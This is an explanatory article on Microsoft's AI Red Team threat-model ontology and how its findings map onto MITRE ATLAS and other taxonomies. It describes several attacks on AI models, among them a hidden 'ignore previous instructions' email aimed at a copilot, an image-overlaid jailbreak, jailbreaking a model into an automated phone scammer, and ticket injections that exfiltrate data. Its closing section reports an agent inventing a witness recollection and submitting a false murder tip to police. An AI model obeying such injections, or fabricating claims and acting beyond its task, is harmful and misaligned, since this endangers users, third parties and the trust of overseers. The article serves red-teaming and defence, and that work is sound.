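# The threat model ontology of Microsoft's AI Red Team

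## What the ontology is and what its parts mean

The AI Red Team ontology is a format for recording how a generative AI product can go wrong, either under attack or in ordinary use. Microsoft's AI Red Team (AIRT), which tests the company's AI products by imitating attackers and everyday users, built it for internal use. Every finding names a System, an Actor, the tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) involved, a Weakness and an Impact. The team published the ontology in January 2025 in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), along with eight lessons and five case studies from its operations.

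### Red teams, threat models and ontologies

A red team attacks its own side with permission. The glossary entry *red team* from NIST, the US standards institute, describes a group that imitates a likely adversary to show what a successful attack would do and which defences work. AIRT also imitates people who mean no harm and run into a failure by accident.

A threat model describes who might attack something, how, and to what effect. NIST defines *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that covers both attack and defense. A threat model can cover a single piece of data, an application or a whole computing environment.

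The word "ontology" comes from philosophy, where it means the study of what exists. Computer scientists use it more narrowly, for a fixed set of kinds of things and the relations between them. A taxonomy is simpler, just a list of categories for sorting things. A hospital's list of diagnoses is a taxonomy, while a blank medical chart with spaces for patient, symptoms, cause and treatment is closer to an ontology.

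AIRT has produced both a taxonomy and an ontology. In April 2025 it published a taxonomy of the ways agents fail, where an agent is an AI system that takes actions, for example through software tools. Fourteen months later, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven categories. One is goal hijacking, in which an attacker's instructions look like part of the legitimate task but quietly redirect the agent towards a different goal. The ontology doesn't need a category for goal hijacking, because a tester who achieved it would record whom they were imitating, what they did, which flaw let them do it and what resulted. An ontology falls short only when some detail of a finding fits none of its parts, which should happen less often than a new kind of failure fitting none of a taxonomy's categories. But an ontology is harder to fix, because adding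 a part changes how every finding is recorded.

### The team and its reasons for wanting one format

Microsoft set up AIRT in 2018. Bullwinkel and colleagues recall that the team at first mostly looked for conventional security flaws and tried evasion attacks on older machine-learning models, in which a tester alters an input until the model gets it wrong. The team works independently of the product teams. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), AIRT red-teams the highest-risk systems and models before release, and product teams do their own red teaming with tools and guidance from expert red teamers.

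Between 2021 and October 2024, the team carried out more than 80 operations covering more than 100 products. SC Media, in *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, put the split at 45% AI-powered apps and features, 24% models, 16% plugins and 15% copilots (Microsoft's word for its AI assistants). So about three quarters of what the team tested was software with a model inside it, rather than a model on its own.

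Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute the growth of the red team's work to two trends. First, the scope widened as models acquired abilities that brought new kinds of risk and began to handle images and audio, which give an attacker more ways in. Agents also received higher privileges and access to outside tools, so a successful attack could do more damage. Second, Microsoft was building far more AI products than before. Testing them all by hand became impractical, so the team wrote PyRIT, an open-source Python framework that automates part of the job.

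Both trends have continued. By Microsoft's count, the team ran 67 operations in 2024. That figure and the total of 80-odd since 2021 cover slightly different months, but together they suggest that most of the work behind the ontology took place in 2024. The number passed 100 in 2025, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). Microsoft's July 2026 post *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* adds multilingual harms and "alignment failures" to the scope of AI red teaming.

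An AI red team collects very different kinds of findings. Some, such as stolen credentials, go to security engineers, who have had decades to agree on how to report them. Others, such as a chatbot responding badly to a user in distress, go to quite different specialists, who have much less of a shared vocabulary. In its announcement of the paper, Microsoft (2025) presented the ontology as a cohesive way to interpret and communicate both kinds. The evidence for this is five case studies, which range from an outdated video-processing component to a chatbot's handling of distress. They show that the format can cover that range, but the team chose the cases itself and did not compare the format with any other.

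### The definitions

Bullwinkel and colleagues define the parts as follows.

- System: the model or application under test, taken as a whole from input to output.
- Actor: "The person or persons being emulated by AIRT." The Actor's intent can be adversarial, as with a scammer, or benign, as with a typical chatbot user.
- TTPs: the tactics, techniques and procedures that the team uses.
  - Tactic: "High-level stages of an attack", such as reconnaissance or gaining access to the model.
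  - Technique: "Methods used to complete an objective", such as active scanning or a jailbreak (a prompt or other method that makes a model produce what its safety training should withhold).
  - Procedure: the steps that someone would have to follow to repeat the attack with those tactics and techniques.
- Weakness: a vulnerability in the System, or several of them, without which the attack could not happen.
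- Impact: "The downstream impact created by the attack", such as privilege escalation or the generation of harmful content.

Where it can, the team takes its names for tactics and techniques from two catalogues kept by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of tactics and techniques seen in attacks on computer systems, and MITRE ATLAS, which is modelled on it, covers attacks on AI systems. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public numbered list of types of software and hardware weakness, is a similar resource for Weaknesses.

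The ontology divides impacts into security and safety. Security impacts include stealing or manipulating data and dumping credentials. Safety impacts involve illegal or harmful content, such as hate speech, material on violence and self-harm, and child abuse content. The team defines the safety categories with Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI.

Most of this is easy enough to follow, but some of the parts are easy to confuse in practice.

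A technique is something the Actor does, while a Weakness is a flaw in the System that exists whether or not anyone exploits it. In one case study, the testers overlaid malicious instructions on an image and sent it to a model that accepts both images and text. The technique was prompt injection, meaning input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. The Weakness was insufficient safety training. The distinction matters for repairs because a filter that blocks one known jailbreak counters a technique without fixing the Weakness.

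Microsoft does not classify prompt injection consistently. It is a technique in that case study. Bullwinkel and colleagues also mention it in their paragraph on security impacts, as an example of an attack on the underlying model. In the announcement, Microsoft discussed it under the heading "Model-level weaknesses". Anyone counting prompt injections across many findings would first have to decide which part of the ontology to look in.

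Model output is also easy to confuse with downstream Impact, and the definition of Impact doesn't clarify the difference much, because it is circular (an Impact is an impact) and its examples include the generation of harmful content, which is an output. The case studies use Impact for both. For the image attack, the Impact is "Generation of illegal content", which the testers saw on their screens. In another case study, the testers built an automated phone scammer out of a language model and speech software, and the Impact is that a user falls victim to a scam and perhaps loses money or has their identity stolen. That system was a proof of concept, so the entry describes what could happen rather than what the testers observed.

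Bullwinkel and colleagues sort their products into "models", which typically sit on a cloud endpoint and answer requests, and "systems", which integrate a model into a copilot, plugin or other application. The ontology's System covers both. The tester should say which one was attacked, because an attack that works on a bare model may fail against the finished product, where other components such as input filters can block it. An application can also have vulnerabilities in its databases or cloud resources that testing the model would not reveal.

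### How the parts connect

In the ontology, roughly speaking, an Actor uses TTPs to exploit a Weakness in a System, and this creates an Impact. None of these links is one-to-one. An attack often combines several TTPs, which may exploit several Weaknesses and create several Impacts.

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an operation that shows why the format has to allow for more than one technique. The testers wrote all of their prompt injections by hand. They first used injections in a low-resource language, one with comparatively little text for a model to learn from, to find out which internal Python functions the application had. They then used another kind of injection to make the application generate a script that ran those functions. Finally, they executed the script and extracted private user data. No single technique would have got them to the data, and a record with room for only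 one would have left out most of the attack.

The diagram contains one more element, Mitigation, and a single Weakness may need more than one mitigation. The paper's list of definitions omits Mitigation, and the case studies end with the damage and have no entry for the fix. This is because AIRT's job at Microsoft is to identify risks, while product teams have the resources to develop fixes.

### A worked example: the email copilot

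Bullwinkel and colleagues illustrate the ontology with an imagined copilot that summarises a user's emails. A scammer sends the user an email containing a hidden instruction, and the copilot reads the email and puts a malicious link in its output. They tell this as a short story and do not fill in the form, so the table below fills it in and marks which entries come from the paper.

| Part | Entry | Basis |
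|---|---|---|
| System | A copilot, based on a language model, that can summarise a user's emails | Stated |
| Actor | A scammer, with adversarial intent | Stated |
| Tactic | Initial access | Inferred |
| Technique | Cross-prompt injection (XPIA): prompt injection hidden in content that the model reads | Stated as the attack; its place in this row is inferred |
| Procedure | 1) Send an email with a hidden instruction to "ignore previous instructions" and output a malicious link. 2) Wait for the user to ask for a summary. 3) Wait for the user to click. | Step 1 stated; step 3 mentioned as a possibility; step 2 inferred |
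| Weakness | Language models often struggle to tell system-level instructions from user data | Stated |
| Impact | Theft of data or installation of malware, depending on the link | Stated |
| Mitigation | None | Not given |

The tactic is the least certain entry. "Initial access", the stage at which an attacker first gets in, has decent support because Microsoft reported, after a year of testing agents, that cross-prompt injection through outside content was still the most reliable way to get in. But in the case study with the image, the team filed prompt injection under a different tactic, defence evasion, so two careful testers could fill in this row differently and each have a precedent.

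A second Weakness probably belongs in the table. The attack does harm only if the copilot displays a working link from a stranger's email, and a product team could prevent that without changing the model. The paper doesn't mention this second Weakness, but its scheme allows for it.

The example also separates output from Impact more clearly than some of the case studies do. The output is the link, and the harm happens afterwards on the user's computer, only if the user clicks. The ontology has no component for the victim. The Actor is the scammer, so the user appears only in the description of the Impact.

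The last row is empty, but Microsoft has since listed several defences against this kind of attack. "Spotlighting" helps a model distinguish trusted from untrusted content, which directly addresses the stated Weakness. Fine-grained permissions don't address the Weakness, but they limit what an attacker can do after a successful injection. Using both makes sense, which is presumably why the ontology allows several Mitigations per Weakness.

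### Starting from the end

Although Impact comes last in the diagram, the team begins there when it plans an operation. It first asks what harm the product could plausibly cause, then works backwards to how an adversary might bring that harm about. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that this is more likely to produce useful findings than starting from a favourite attack and seeing what it breaks. In their example, one company uses a language model as a creative writing assistant and another uses the same model to summarise patient records. The same attacks might work on both products, so a tester who began with the attacks would have no reason to treat them differently, even though the potential for harm is much greater in the healthcare setting.

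In an extension of the paper's example, the Impact might be that a doctor acts on a summary that leaves out an allergy. Working backwards, the tester might consider two possible Actors, a hostile outsider who plants an instruction in a referral letter or a tired doctor who innocently pastes in a badly formatted record. These Actors lead to quite different tests, even though the Impact is the same.

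The System's capabilities also help narrow down which attacks to test. Larger models can often read base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits, so an attacker can use it to disguise malicious instructions. A small model may not understand base64, so testing it for this attack would likely waste time. In its tests of Microsoft's Phi-3 language models, the team also found that the larger ones were generally better at following users' instructions, which customers want but which may make the models easier to jailbreak.

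In *Threat Modeling with ATT&CK*, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense recommends much the same order for ordinary computer systems. Analysts first draw how data flows through the system, then identify the components whose loss would cause the mission to fail, and only then look for TTPs that could be used against those components. AIRT counts more kinds of harm as losses, since the person harmed by a scam may have no connection to the organisation that runs the model.

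A red team can't work backwards from a harm it hasn't thought of. Microsoft's team acknowledges that real-world impacts are often difficult to anticipate, and new model abilities can bring harms that nobody fully understands yet. The team therefore explores unfamiliar scenarios, such as what a scammer could do with a highly persuasive model, and uses what it finds to help define new categories of harm. This is sensible, but it means that some of the exploring has to happen before the Impact entry can be written.

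The paper leaves open how far red teams should standardise their practices so that they can communicate their methods and findings clearly. Bullwinkel and colleagues call the ontology a step in the right direction, but they acknowledge that individual frameworks are often too restrictive and encourage other teams to use theirs in a modular way. A team that tests only for harmful content could, for instance, keep Actor, Weakness and Impact and replace the MITRE labels with its own list of prompting methods. Its findings would then be harder to compare with Microsoft's, and allowing such comparisons is a large part of the purpose of a common format.

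## How attacks are labelled with MITRE's catalogues, and how other taxonomies differ

The tactic and technique labels are the only part of the format that Microsoft's team mostly took from another source, MITRE's catalogues. Using existing labels saves work and helps outsiders recognise an attack quickly. But MITRE keeps revising its catalogues, so a label can go out of date even if the finding hasn't changed.

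### How ATLAS is built

Most of the labels come from ATLAS. MITRE and Microsoft launched the framework in 2020, according to the trade news service Inside Cybersecurity. It was first called the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. When MITRE ATLAS (2021) got its own website in June 2021, the catalogue had 16 tactics (14 of them from ATT&CK), 30 techniques and 13 case studies.

In 2023 MITRE and Microsoft added material on generative AI to ATLAS, drawing on incidents from that year. In one, prompt injection against MathGPT, an app that used GPT-3 to answer maths questions, exposed the app's API key, which an attacker could have used to run up charges on its account. The entries for prompt injection and jailbreaks both date from October 2023. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar of Microsoft, who later co-wrote the paper on the ontology, called ATLAS a "de facto Rosetta Stone" for security professionals. When Microsoft's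 testers label a finding with ATLAS, they are using a vocabulary that their own company helped to write. This probably makes the labels fit their work better, but it also makes them a less independent check on it.

A tactic in ATLAS is an adversary's goal, such as gaining access to the AI system or stealing data from it. A technique is a way of achieving that goal, and one technique can serve several tactics. Some techniques have sub-techniques. Prompt injection, for example, can be direct, indirect (through content the model reads) or triggered by a later event. ATLAS also lists mitigations, and its case studies break attacks into ordered steps, each labelled with a technique and the tactic it served.

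MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) introduced a rating of the evidence for each technique. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it. In the July 2026 edition, MITRE ATLAS (2026) rates direct prompt injection as realized and indirect prompt injection as demonstrated.

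One of the case studies in that edition closely resembles the email copilot in Microsoft's paper. A researcher put instructions for Google's Gemini assistant in the body of a long email, and MITRE splits the attack into six steps:

1. The researcher writes the prompt (Resource Development).
2. The researcher sends the email (Initial Access).
3. The user asks Gemini about the email, and Gemini follows the instructions (Execution).
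4. The instructions tell Gemini to wait for the user's next request, which gets around controls on automatic tool use (Defense Evasion).
5. Gemini calls a tool that can search the user's files (Privilege Escalation).
6. The tool finds a private document and puts its text in the chat (Collection).

MITRE's current scheme helps with the tactic, the least certain row of the email copilot table. It classifies sending the email as Initial Access and the injection itself as Execution, so the table needed a separate row for each.

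### What the ontology borrows and what it adds

Bullwinkel and colleagues use MITRE's labels "whenever possible". Of the ten technique entries in their five case studies, six come from ATLAS and three from ATT&CK. The remaining entry, role-playing with a chatbot, has no MITRE number.

ATLAS describes prompt injection in general, whereas a record in Microsoft's format describes what happened when somebody tried it on a particular product. The team therefore needs to record the System, the Actor, the Procedure and the Weakness. ATLAS has no list of weaknesses, so in one case study the team uses the CWE for the Weakness.

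MITRE's and Microsoft's schemes differ most in how they treat Impact. In both ATT&CK and ATLAS, Impact is a tactic, like Reconnaissance, so it's something an adversary is trying to do. MITRE defines it in ATLAS as manipulating, interrupting, eroding confidence in, or destroying AI systems and data. In Microsoft's format, Impact is the outcome, whether or not anyone intended it.

Microsoft's Impact field also covers more than MITRE's Impact tactic. It includes stealing data and dumping credentials, which MITRE files under two other tactics, Exfiltration and Credential Access. Anyone who took labels for Microsoft's field only from MITRE's Impact tactic would miss both.

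ATLAS includes harm to people under its technique External Harms (AML.T0048), which covers harms outside the system that the adversary has abused. Four of its five sub-techniques are financial, reputational, societal and user harm, and the fifth is theft of AI intellectual property. MITRE's example of societal harm is exposing children to vulgar content, which Microsoft would call a safety impact. ATLAS, like Microsoft's ontology, therefore covers safety as well as security.

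ATLAS differs in treating External Harms as a technique. In one ATLAS case study, a researcher used instructions hidden in a shared document to plant false facts in ChatGPT's memory. The last step, "User Harm", is that the victim is misinformed, and it has the same form as the earlier step of hiding the text. This works well when an attacker wants the harm but much less well when nobody does, which is a problem for the innocent Actors that Microsoft also imitates.

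### Three attacks, field by field

Three of the five published case studies have a hostile Actor. The labels below are those in the paper, with the procedures shortened.

| Part | Image jailbreak (case study 1) | Automated scam (case study 2) | Video application (case study 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Vision language model | State-of-the-art language model | Generative AI application |
| Actor | Adversarial user | Scammer | Adversarial user |
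| Tactics and techniques | ML Model Access: ML Model Inference API Access (AML.T0040). Defense Evasion: LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) | ML Model Access: ML Model Inference API Access (AML.T0040). Defense Evasion: LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054) | Reconnaissance: Active Scanning (T1595). Initial Access: Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190). Privilege Escalation: Exploitation for Privilege Escalation (T1068) |
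| Procedure | Put malicious instructions on an image and send it to the model | Jailbreak the model, then connect it to speech software in both directions | Scan the application's services, send a malicious media file and watch the responses for internal details |
| Weakness | Insufficient safety training | Insufficient safety training | CWE-918: Server-Side Request Forgery |
| Impact | Generation of illegal content | User falls victim to a scam | Unauthorized privilege escalation |

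In the first case, the testers tried several techniques and found that the model's image input was much easier to jailbreak than its text input. The model usually refused a request for illegal content when they typed it, but it often complied when they overlaid the instructions on an image.

The paper calls this attack a jailbreak in the case study's title but prompt injection in the technique field. Both labels are defensible because MITRE's definitions overlap. Its entry for direct prompt injection mentions misusing a model to generate harmful content, and its entry for jailbreaks covers getting a model to produce what it should withhold. A search by MITRE's number for jailbreaks would miss this case, the paper's first jailbreak, because it is labelled as prompt injection.

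For the automated scam, the testers first told the model that no users would be harmed, which was enough to make it comply. They also described persuasion tactics it could use. They then connected its output to a speech generator with a controllable tone, and its input to speech recognition, so that it could hold a spoken conversation.

Only the first of these steps has a technique label. The speech software, which turns a jailbroken chatbot into a phone scammer, appears only in the Procedure. MITRE had a similar entry at the time, since a copy of its ATLAS data from no later than November 2024 lists the use of language models as social engineers, mainly to extract private information such as passwords. In April 2026 MITRE added deepfake-assisted phishing, which includes phone calls in a cloned voice. Neither entry matches exactly, because the testers' system had a broader aim than stealing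 passwords and didn't need to impersonate anyone in particular. The Impact would be easier to label, as financial or user harm under External Harms, but the paper describes it in its own words.

The video application was vulnerable to a much older kind of attack, server-side request forgery, because it used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common open-source video tool. In this attack, the attacker gets a server to send requests that the attacker couldn't send directly, for example to machines inside a company's network. Here, the attacker needed only a malicious video file to do this.

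All three technique labels come from ATT&CK, and only the System's name in the record relates to AI. Below the record, Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the service updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without access to network resources. The update removes the known flaw, and the isolation limits the damage if someone finds another.

The Impact is less satisfactory because it repeats the third tactic, privilege escalation. In MITRE's scheme, attackers escalate privileges on the way to their real objective. The record omits what an intruder could have reached with the extra privileges and who would have suffered, whereas the scam's Impact includes the harm to the victim's finances. Anyone comparing the two records by Impact would be comparing an intermediate step in one attack with the final harm of another.

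### How the labels have aged

Case study 1 lists prompt injection under Defense Evasion, which was correct when the paper came out in January 2025. The 2024 copy of MITRE's data lists prompt injection under four tactics: Initial Access, Persistence, Privilege Escalation and Defense Evasion.

The label was out of date within about three months of publication. Trend Micro's Japanese guide *MITRE ATLASとは何か* ("What is MITRE ATLAS?", 2025) covers four tactics in the April 2025 version of ATLAS. In that version, prompt injection is listed under Execution and no longer under Persistence, Privilege Escalation or Defense Evasion. MITRE's list of updates has only two releases between October 2024 and that version, in March and April 2025, so the change most likely came in one of them.

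In the July 2026 data, MITRE files the prompt injections against Slack's AI assistant, Gemini, ChatGPT and an agent connected to Atlassian's support software under Execution. Case study 2 uses the jailbreak label, and its tactic, Defense Evasion, is still current. Trend Micro found jailbreaks under that tactic in 2025, and MITRE's 2026 entry for jailbreaks still mentions it. The image attack's tactic would also be current if the testers had labelled the attack as a jailbreak.

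Neither tactic fits the image attack well. MITRE defines Defense Evasion in ATLAS as trying to avoid detection by AI-enabled security software, but the testers were trying to get past the model's own refusals. Execution means trying to run malicious code, but the image attack produced text. ATLAS took both tactics from a catalogue of attacks on computer networks, where running code and avoiding detection are basic steps.

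MITRE has also changed some names. "ML Model Access" is now "AI Model Access", and the technique AML.T0040 has gone from "ML Model Inference API Access" to "AI Model Inference API Access". These changes matter less because the numbers are the same. But an entry's meaning can change even if its number doesn't. In September 2025, MITRE renamed AML.T0053 from "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation" and revised the entry, which now covers any use of an agent's tools by an adversary.

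The catalogue is also growing, so a tester who found no suitable label in 2024 might find one now. In September 2025 it had 66 techniques and 33 case studies. Cunningham (2026) describes further techniques, mitigations and case studies from Secure AI, a project of the Center for Threat-Informed Defense and its industry partners.

ATT&CK also changed in April 2026, when version 19 split Defense Evasion into two tactics, Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE ATT&CK, *Updates*, 2026). ATLAS still had Defense Evasion as a single tactic in its July data, so a label that was current in ATLAS was obsolete in ATT&CK. This does not affect case study 5, because none of its three techniques is under Defense Evasion.

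Version 20 followed in October. The notes for that month in MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) mention new AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques, as well as an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. This makes the boundary between the catalogues less clear, and they already overlapped. For example, exploiting a public-facing application is T1190 in ATT&CK and AML.T0049 in ATLAS, so two testers could correctly record the same step under different numbers.

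Differences between catalogues and versions are at most a nuisance for a single finding, since the Procedure still describes what the testers did. They matter more to a team that counts its findings by tactic. If testers always used the latest catalogue, Defense Evasion would appear to become rarer in the spring of 2025, even if attackers had changed nothing. A record should therefore state the catalogue and version for each label, but none of the five case studies does. Knowing the version would let someone convert old labels to new ones, unless MITRE has split a category in a way that requires rereading the finding.

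### What other taxonomies sort

Other well-known taxonomies sort different things from ATLAS. The March 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning sorts attacks, treating predictive and generative AI separately. It classifies them by the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, and by the stage of the machine-learning process that they target. The goals are to make a system unavailable, corrupt its output, extract private information or, for generative AI, misuse the model. These goals could serve as rough headings for Impact, but only where there is an attacker.

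OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance for software developers, keeps top-ten lists of risks, including one for applications built on language models and another for agents. *LLM Threat Coverage Atlas*, a personal website that cross-references such lists, includes several entries from the 2025 list for language models. In the ontology's terms, "Prompt Injection" is a technique, "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses" is a Weakness and "Sensitive Information Disclosure" is an Impact. Mixing these categories is fine in a list of risks for developers, but a tester couldn't use the list as the set of options for any one field.

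The website also shows how poorly the lists match. It maps its own category of prompt manipulation to two entries in OWASP's language-model list, one in OWASP's agent list, two techniques in ATLAS and one in ATT&CK.

Microsoft's taxonomy of agentic AI classifies failures and, unlike NIST's taxonomy, covers those without an attacker. The first version, from April 2025, divides them into security and safety failures, and separates those that are new with agents from those that already existed in other AI systems but matter more in agents. For example, it classifies agent compromise as a new security failure and hallucination as an existing safety failure. Version 2.0, from June 2026, added seven categories, including goal hijacking, and OWASP's agent list has a very similar entry, "Agent Goal Hijack".

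A case study in ATLAS seems to fit goal hijacking and shows how such a failure would look in Microsoft's format. Researchers submitted a support ticket containing instructions for an AI agent. When a support engineer used the agent to help resolve the ticket, the agent collected the details of other tickets and posted them in a reply the researchers could read.

| Part | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
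| System | Claude Sonnet, connected to Atlassian's support software | ATLAS |
| Actor | An outsider posing as a customer, with adversarial intent | Inferred |
| Tactics and techniques | Initial Access: Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093). Execution: indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001). Privilege Escalation: AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053). Exfiltration: Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) | ATLAS, with the preparation and collection steps left out |
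| Catalogue version | ATLAS 2026.07 | Added |
| Procedure | Submit a ticket with instructions in it, wait for an engineer to use the agent on it, then read the reply | ATLAS, shortened |
| Weakness | The agent follows instructions in a ticket. It can also read every ticket and post where outsiders can see | Inferred |
| Impact | Outsiders obtain the details of other people's support requests | Inferred |

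MITRE's account ends with Exfiltration and has no Impact step, so the last row is inferred from whose data was in the tickets. The Weakness row also took some thought, and is probably the most useful to the product team because it suggests two repairs. The team could make the agent better at ignoring instructions in tickets, or remove its access to tickets unrelated to the task.

The term "goal hijacking" doesn't appear in the table, so a manager who wanted to count the agents affected by it would have to read every record and decide case by case. The paper invites readers to use the ontology in a modular way, so they could easily add the taxonomy's category as an extra label. They could then use the taxonomy to find and count similar failures, and the ontology to see what happened in each.

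### Use by other teams

It's hard to tell from outside how many red teams have adopted the format. Microsoft's own paper contains only five records, and other companies' teams don't have to publish theirs. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) cites Microsoft's announcement of the paper, but a citation doesn't prove adoption, because a team can learn from the paper without recording its findings in the same five parts.

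*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red teaming should learn from the older practice of cybersecurity red teaming, and criticises AI red teams for putting little emphasis on practical threat modelling. It recommends that they define an explicit threat model, as specifically as possible, and develop profiles of attackers from real intelligence. Microsoft's format does require testers to name an Actor, but the entry in two of the three hostile case studies is just "Adversarial user". This falls well short of such a profile, because it omits the attacker's goals and resources, and whether anyone like them has been seen attacking similar products.

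## Failures without an attacker, from ordinary users to autonomous agents

MITRE defines its tactics by an adversary's goals, but AI products often fail without one. Microsoft's ontology is meant to cover these failures too. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that it "does not assume adversarial intent", and the Actor is innocent in two of their five case studies.

### The case for a benign Actor

When the team tests for harmful content, it considers two main kinds of Actor. An adversarial user deliberately defeats the safeguards, for instance with a jailbreak or by swapping characters in a prompt. A benign user triggers the same content by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues think the accident is "probably worse", even if the content is identical, and they criticize most AI safety research for assuming a hostile user and overlooking accidents.

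They don't explain why it is worse, but it's easy to think of reasons. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a wedding speech and gets a hateful joke isn't expecting it, unlike someone who spent an afternoon jailbreaking the chatbot to get one. A failure that takes no skill to trigger can also happen to anybody, and most products have far more ordinary users than attackers.

This argument works well for content that hurts the reader, but less well for content that helps the reader hurt someone else. If a chatbot gives out instructions for a weapon, a student who stumbles on them will most likely close the window, while a person who worked hard to extract them may well use them. So the "probably" is needed, and a tester should ask who would be harmed before deciding which Actor matters more.

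Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* gives a better idea of what innocent users do wrong. It describes three common patterns of accidental misuse:

- Users overestimate the system and treat its output as expert judgment.
- They use the output outside the context it was designed for, or assume that safeguards exist where they don't.
- They accept wrong or incomplete answers, typically because the product's design makes errors hard to spot.

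Any of these would make a more useful Actor entry than "Average user", because the tester would know how to behave. For example, a tester playing someone who overestimates a medical chatbot would ask one question and believe the answer.

According to the same guidance, models perform unevenly across languages and dialects, and this matters even when nobody means any harm. Microsoft's testers had used a low-resource language to attack an application and find out its internal functions. People who speak such a language at home encounter the same gap in the model's training through ordinary use. Both cases could be recorded with the same Weakness, and a reader could tell only from the Actor which one the testers had in mind.

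### Two records with an innocent Actor

The table gives every field of the two case studies, lightly shortened.

| Part | User in distress (case study 3) | Gender bias (case study 4) |
|---|---|---|
| System | Chatbot based on a language model | Text-to-image generator |
| Actor | Distressed user | Average user |
| Tactics and techniques | ML Model Access: ML Model Inference API Access (AML.T0040). Defense Evasion: LLM Roleplaying (no identifier) | ML Model Access: ML Model Inference API Access (AML.T0040) |
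| Procedure | Hold a variety of conversations, each over several turns, in which the user is in distress, for example with depressive thoughts or an intent to self-harm | Write prompts that may bring out bias by depicting people without specifying their gender, such as "a secretary" and "a boss" |
| Weakness | Improper safety training | Model bias |
| Impact | Possible adverse effects on the user's mental health and wellbeing | Content that may exacerbate gender-based biases and stereotypes |

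In case study 3, the testers played several distressed people, including one who had lost a loved one, one who wanted mental health advice and one who expressed an intent to self-harm. Most red teamers lack the expertise to judge the chatbot's replies, so the team was writing guidelines with Microsoft Research and experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. The guidelines cover the scenario, examples of acceptable and risky behaviour by the system, and the potential harms to the user. Unlike the ontology's Impact field, they separate the chatbot's behaviour from its effect on the person.

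In case study 4, the prompts described people in everyday scenes without specifying their gender. One prompt asked for a standing secretary talking to a seated boss in a conference room. The testers sent each prompt many times and labelled the people's genders by hand.

An average user would instead ask for one picture of an office, perhaps for a presentation, and might see nothing wrong with it, since a single picture of a female secretary is little evidence of bias. The bias is a pattern across many pictures, so users usually can't see it the way a tester can. It may also harm people who never use the product, such as a woman whose colleagues have seen many pictures of male bosses.

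### Whose techniques are they?

The ontology defines the Actor as whoever the team imitates, but the TTPs as those the team itself uses. This small mismatch doesn't show when the Actor is hostile, because testers imitating a scammer do what a scammer would do, and the same labels describe both. When testers imitate a grieving person, however, the labels have to describe either the person or the tester.

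Case study 3 shows the problem. Its second tactic is Defense Evasion, but a person who tells a chatbot about their depression isn't trying to evade anything. The technique, "LLM Roleplaying", could mean at least two things. MITRE's entry for jailbreaks now lists role-play as a strategy, in which the user has the model play a character to get round its restrictions. The phrase could also refer to the testers, who were playing the part of someone in distress. The paper doesn't make clear which meaning applies.

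The access label suggests that the TTPs describe the tester. Both records list the technique for reaching a model through its API, the interface programmers use. A distressed user would more likely open an app, and ATLAS has a separate technique for access through a finished product (AML.T0047).

This matters to the product team because it affects the fix. If the chatbot responded badly to a plain message about feeling hopeless, the team would have to change how the model handles such messages, and a better jailbreak filter wouldn't help. If it responded badly only after the tester asked it to play a careless friend, the failure is narrower and needs a different fix. It is still worth fixing, since people do ask chatbots to play friends without trying to bypass safeguards. Readers can't tell from the TTPs of case study 3 which of these happened.

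The best defense of Microsoft's ontology is that a tester can still write down a Procedure, the steps needed to repeat the test, whether or not the user is hostile. Case study 4 has only an access technique, yet a reader can tell roughly how to repeat the test. The team can also leave out MITRE's labels where none fits.

That reply is mostly convincing. The field for tactics and techniques adds little when the Actor is innocent, but it does no harm if testers leave it empty. In case study 3, however, they filled it in, so a search for attempts to evade defences would return a case about a person in distress. Testers would avoid this if they used adversarial tactics only for adversarial Actors and recorded any role-play of their own in the Procedure.

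### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

The distressed user and the average user are both people, as the definition of Actor requires. Agents are harder to fit into that definition because an agent can do harm that no person asked for, whether out of malice or by mistake.

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a website for the Philadelphia police. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which had a tip form. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the submission: "I may have information regarding this case." The model also wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the site did not describe the killer.

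Microsoft's red team had nothing to do with this incident, but its format can be filled in as follows.

| Part | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| System | Claude Haiku 4.5, with the ability to act on live websites | Reported |
| Actor | No obvious entry | |
| Tactics and techniques | None | No adversary |
| Procedure | Ask the model to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. It reaches a page with a police tip form, fills in the form and submits it | Reported |
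| Weakness | The instructions did not rule out submitting forms. The model also invented a witness's recollection and sent it to a real police force | First part reported, second inferred |
| Impact | The police website received a false tip about a murder. The site marked it as spam, and it never reached investigators | Reported |
| Mitigation | Anthropic turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations and is modifying its training | Reported |

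Most of the table was easy to fill in, and the Weakness entry suggests two separate repairs. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. Anthropic could add forms to that list. The model's judgment would also need to improve, because a sensible person with the same instructions would have realised that they shouldn't practise filling in forms on a murder inquiry.

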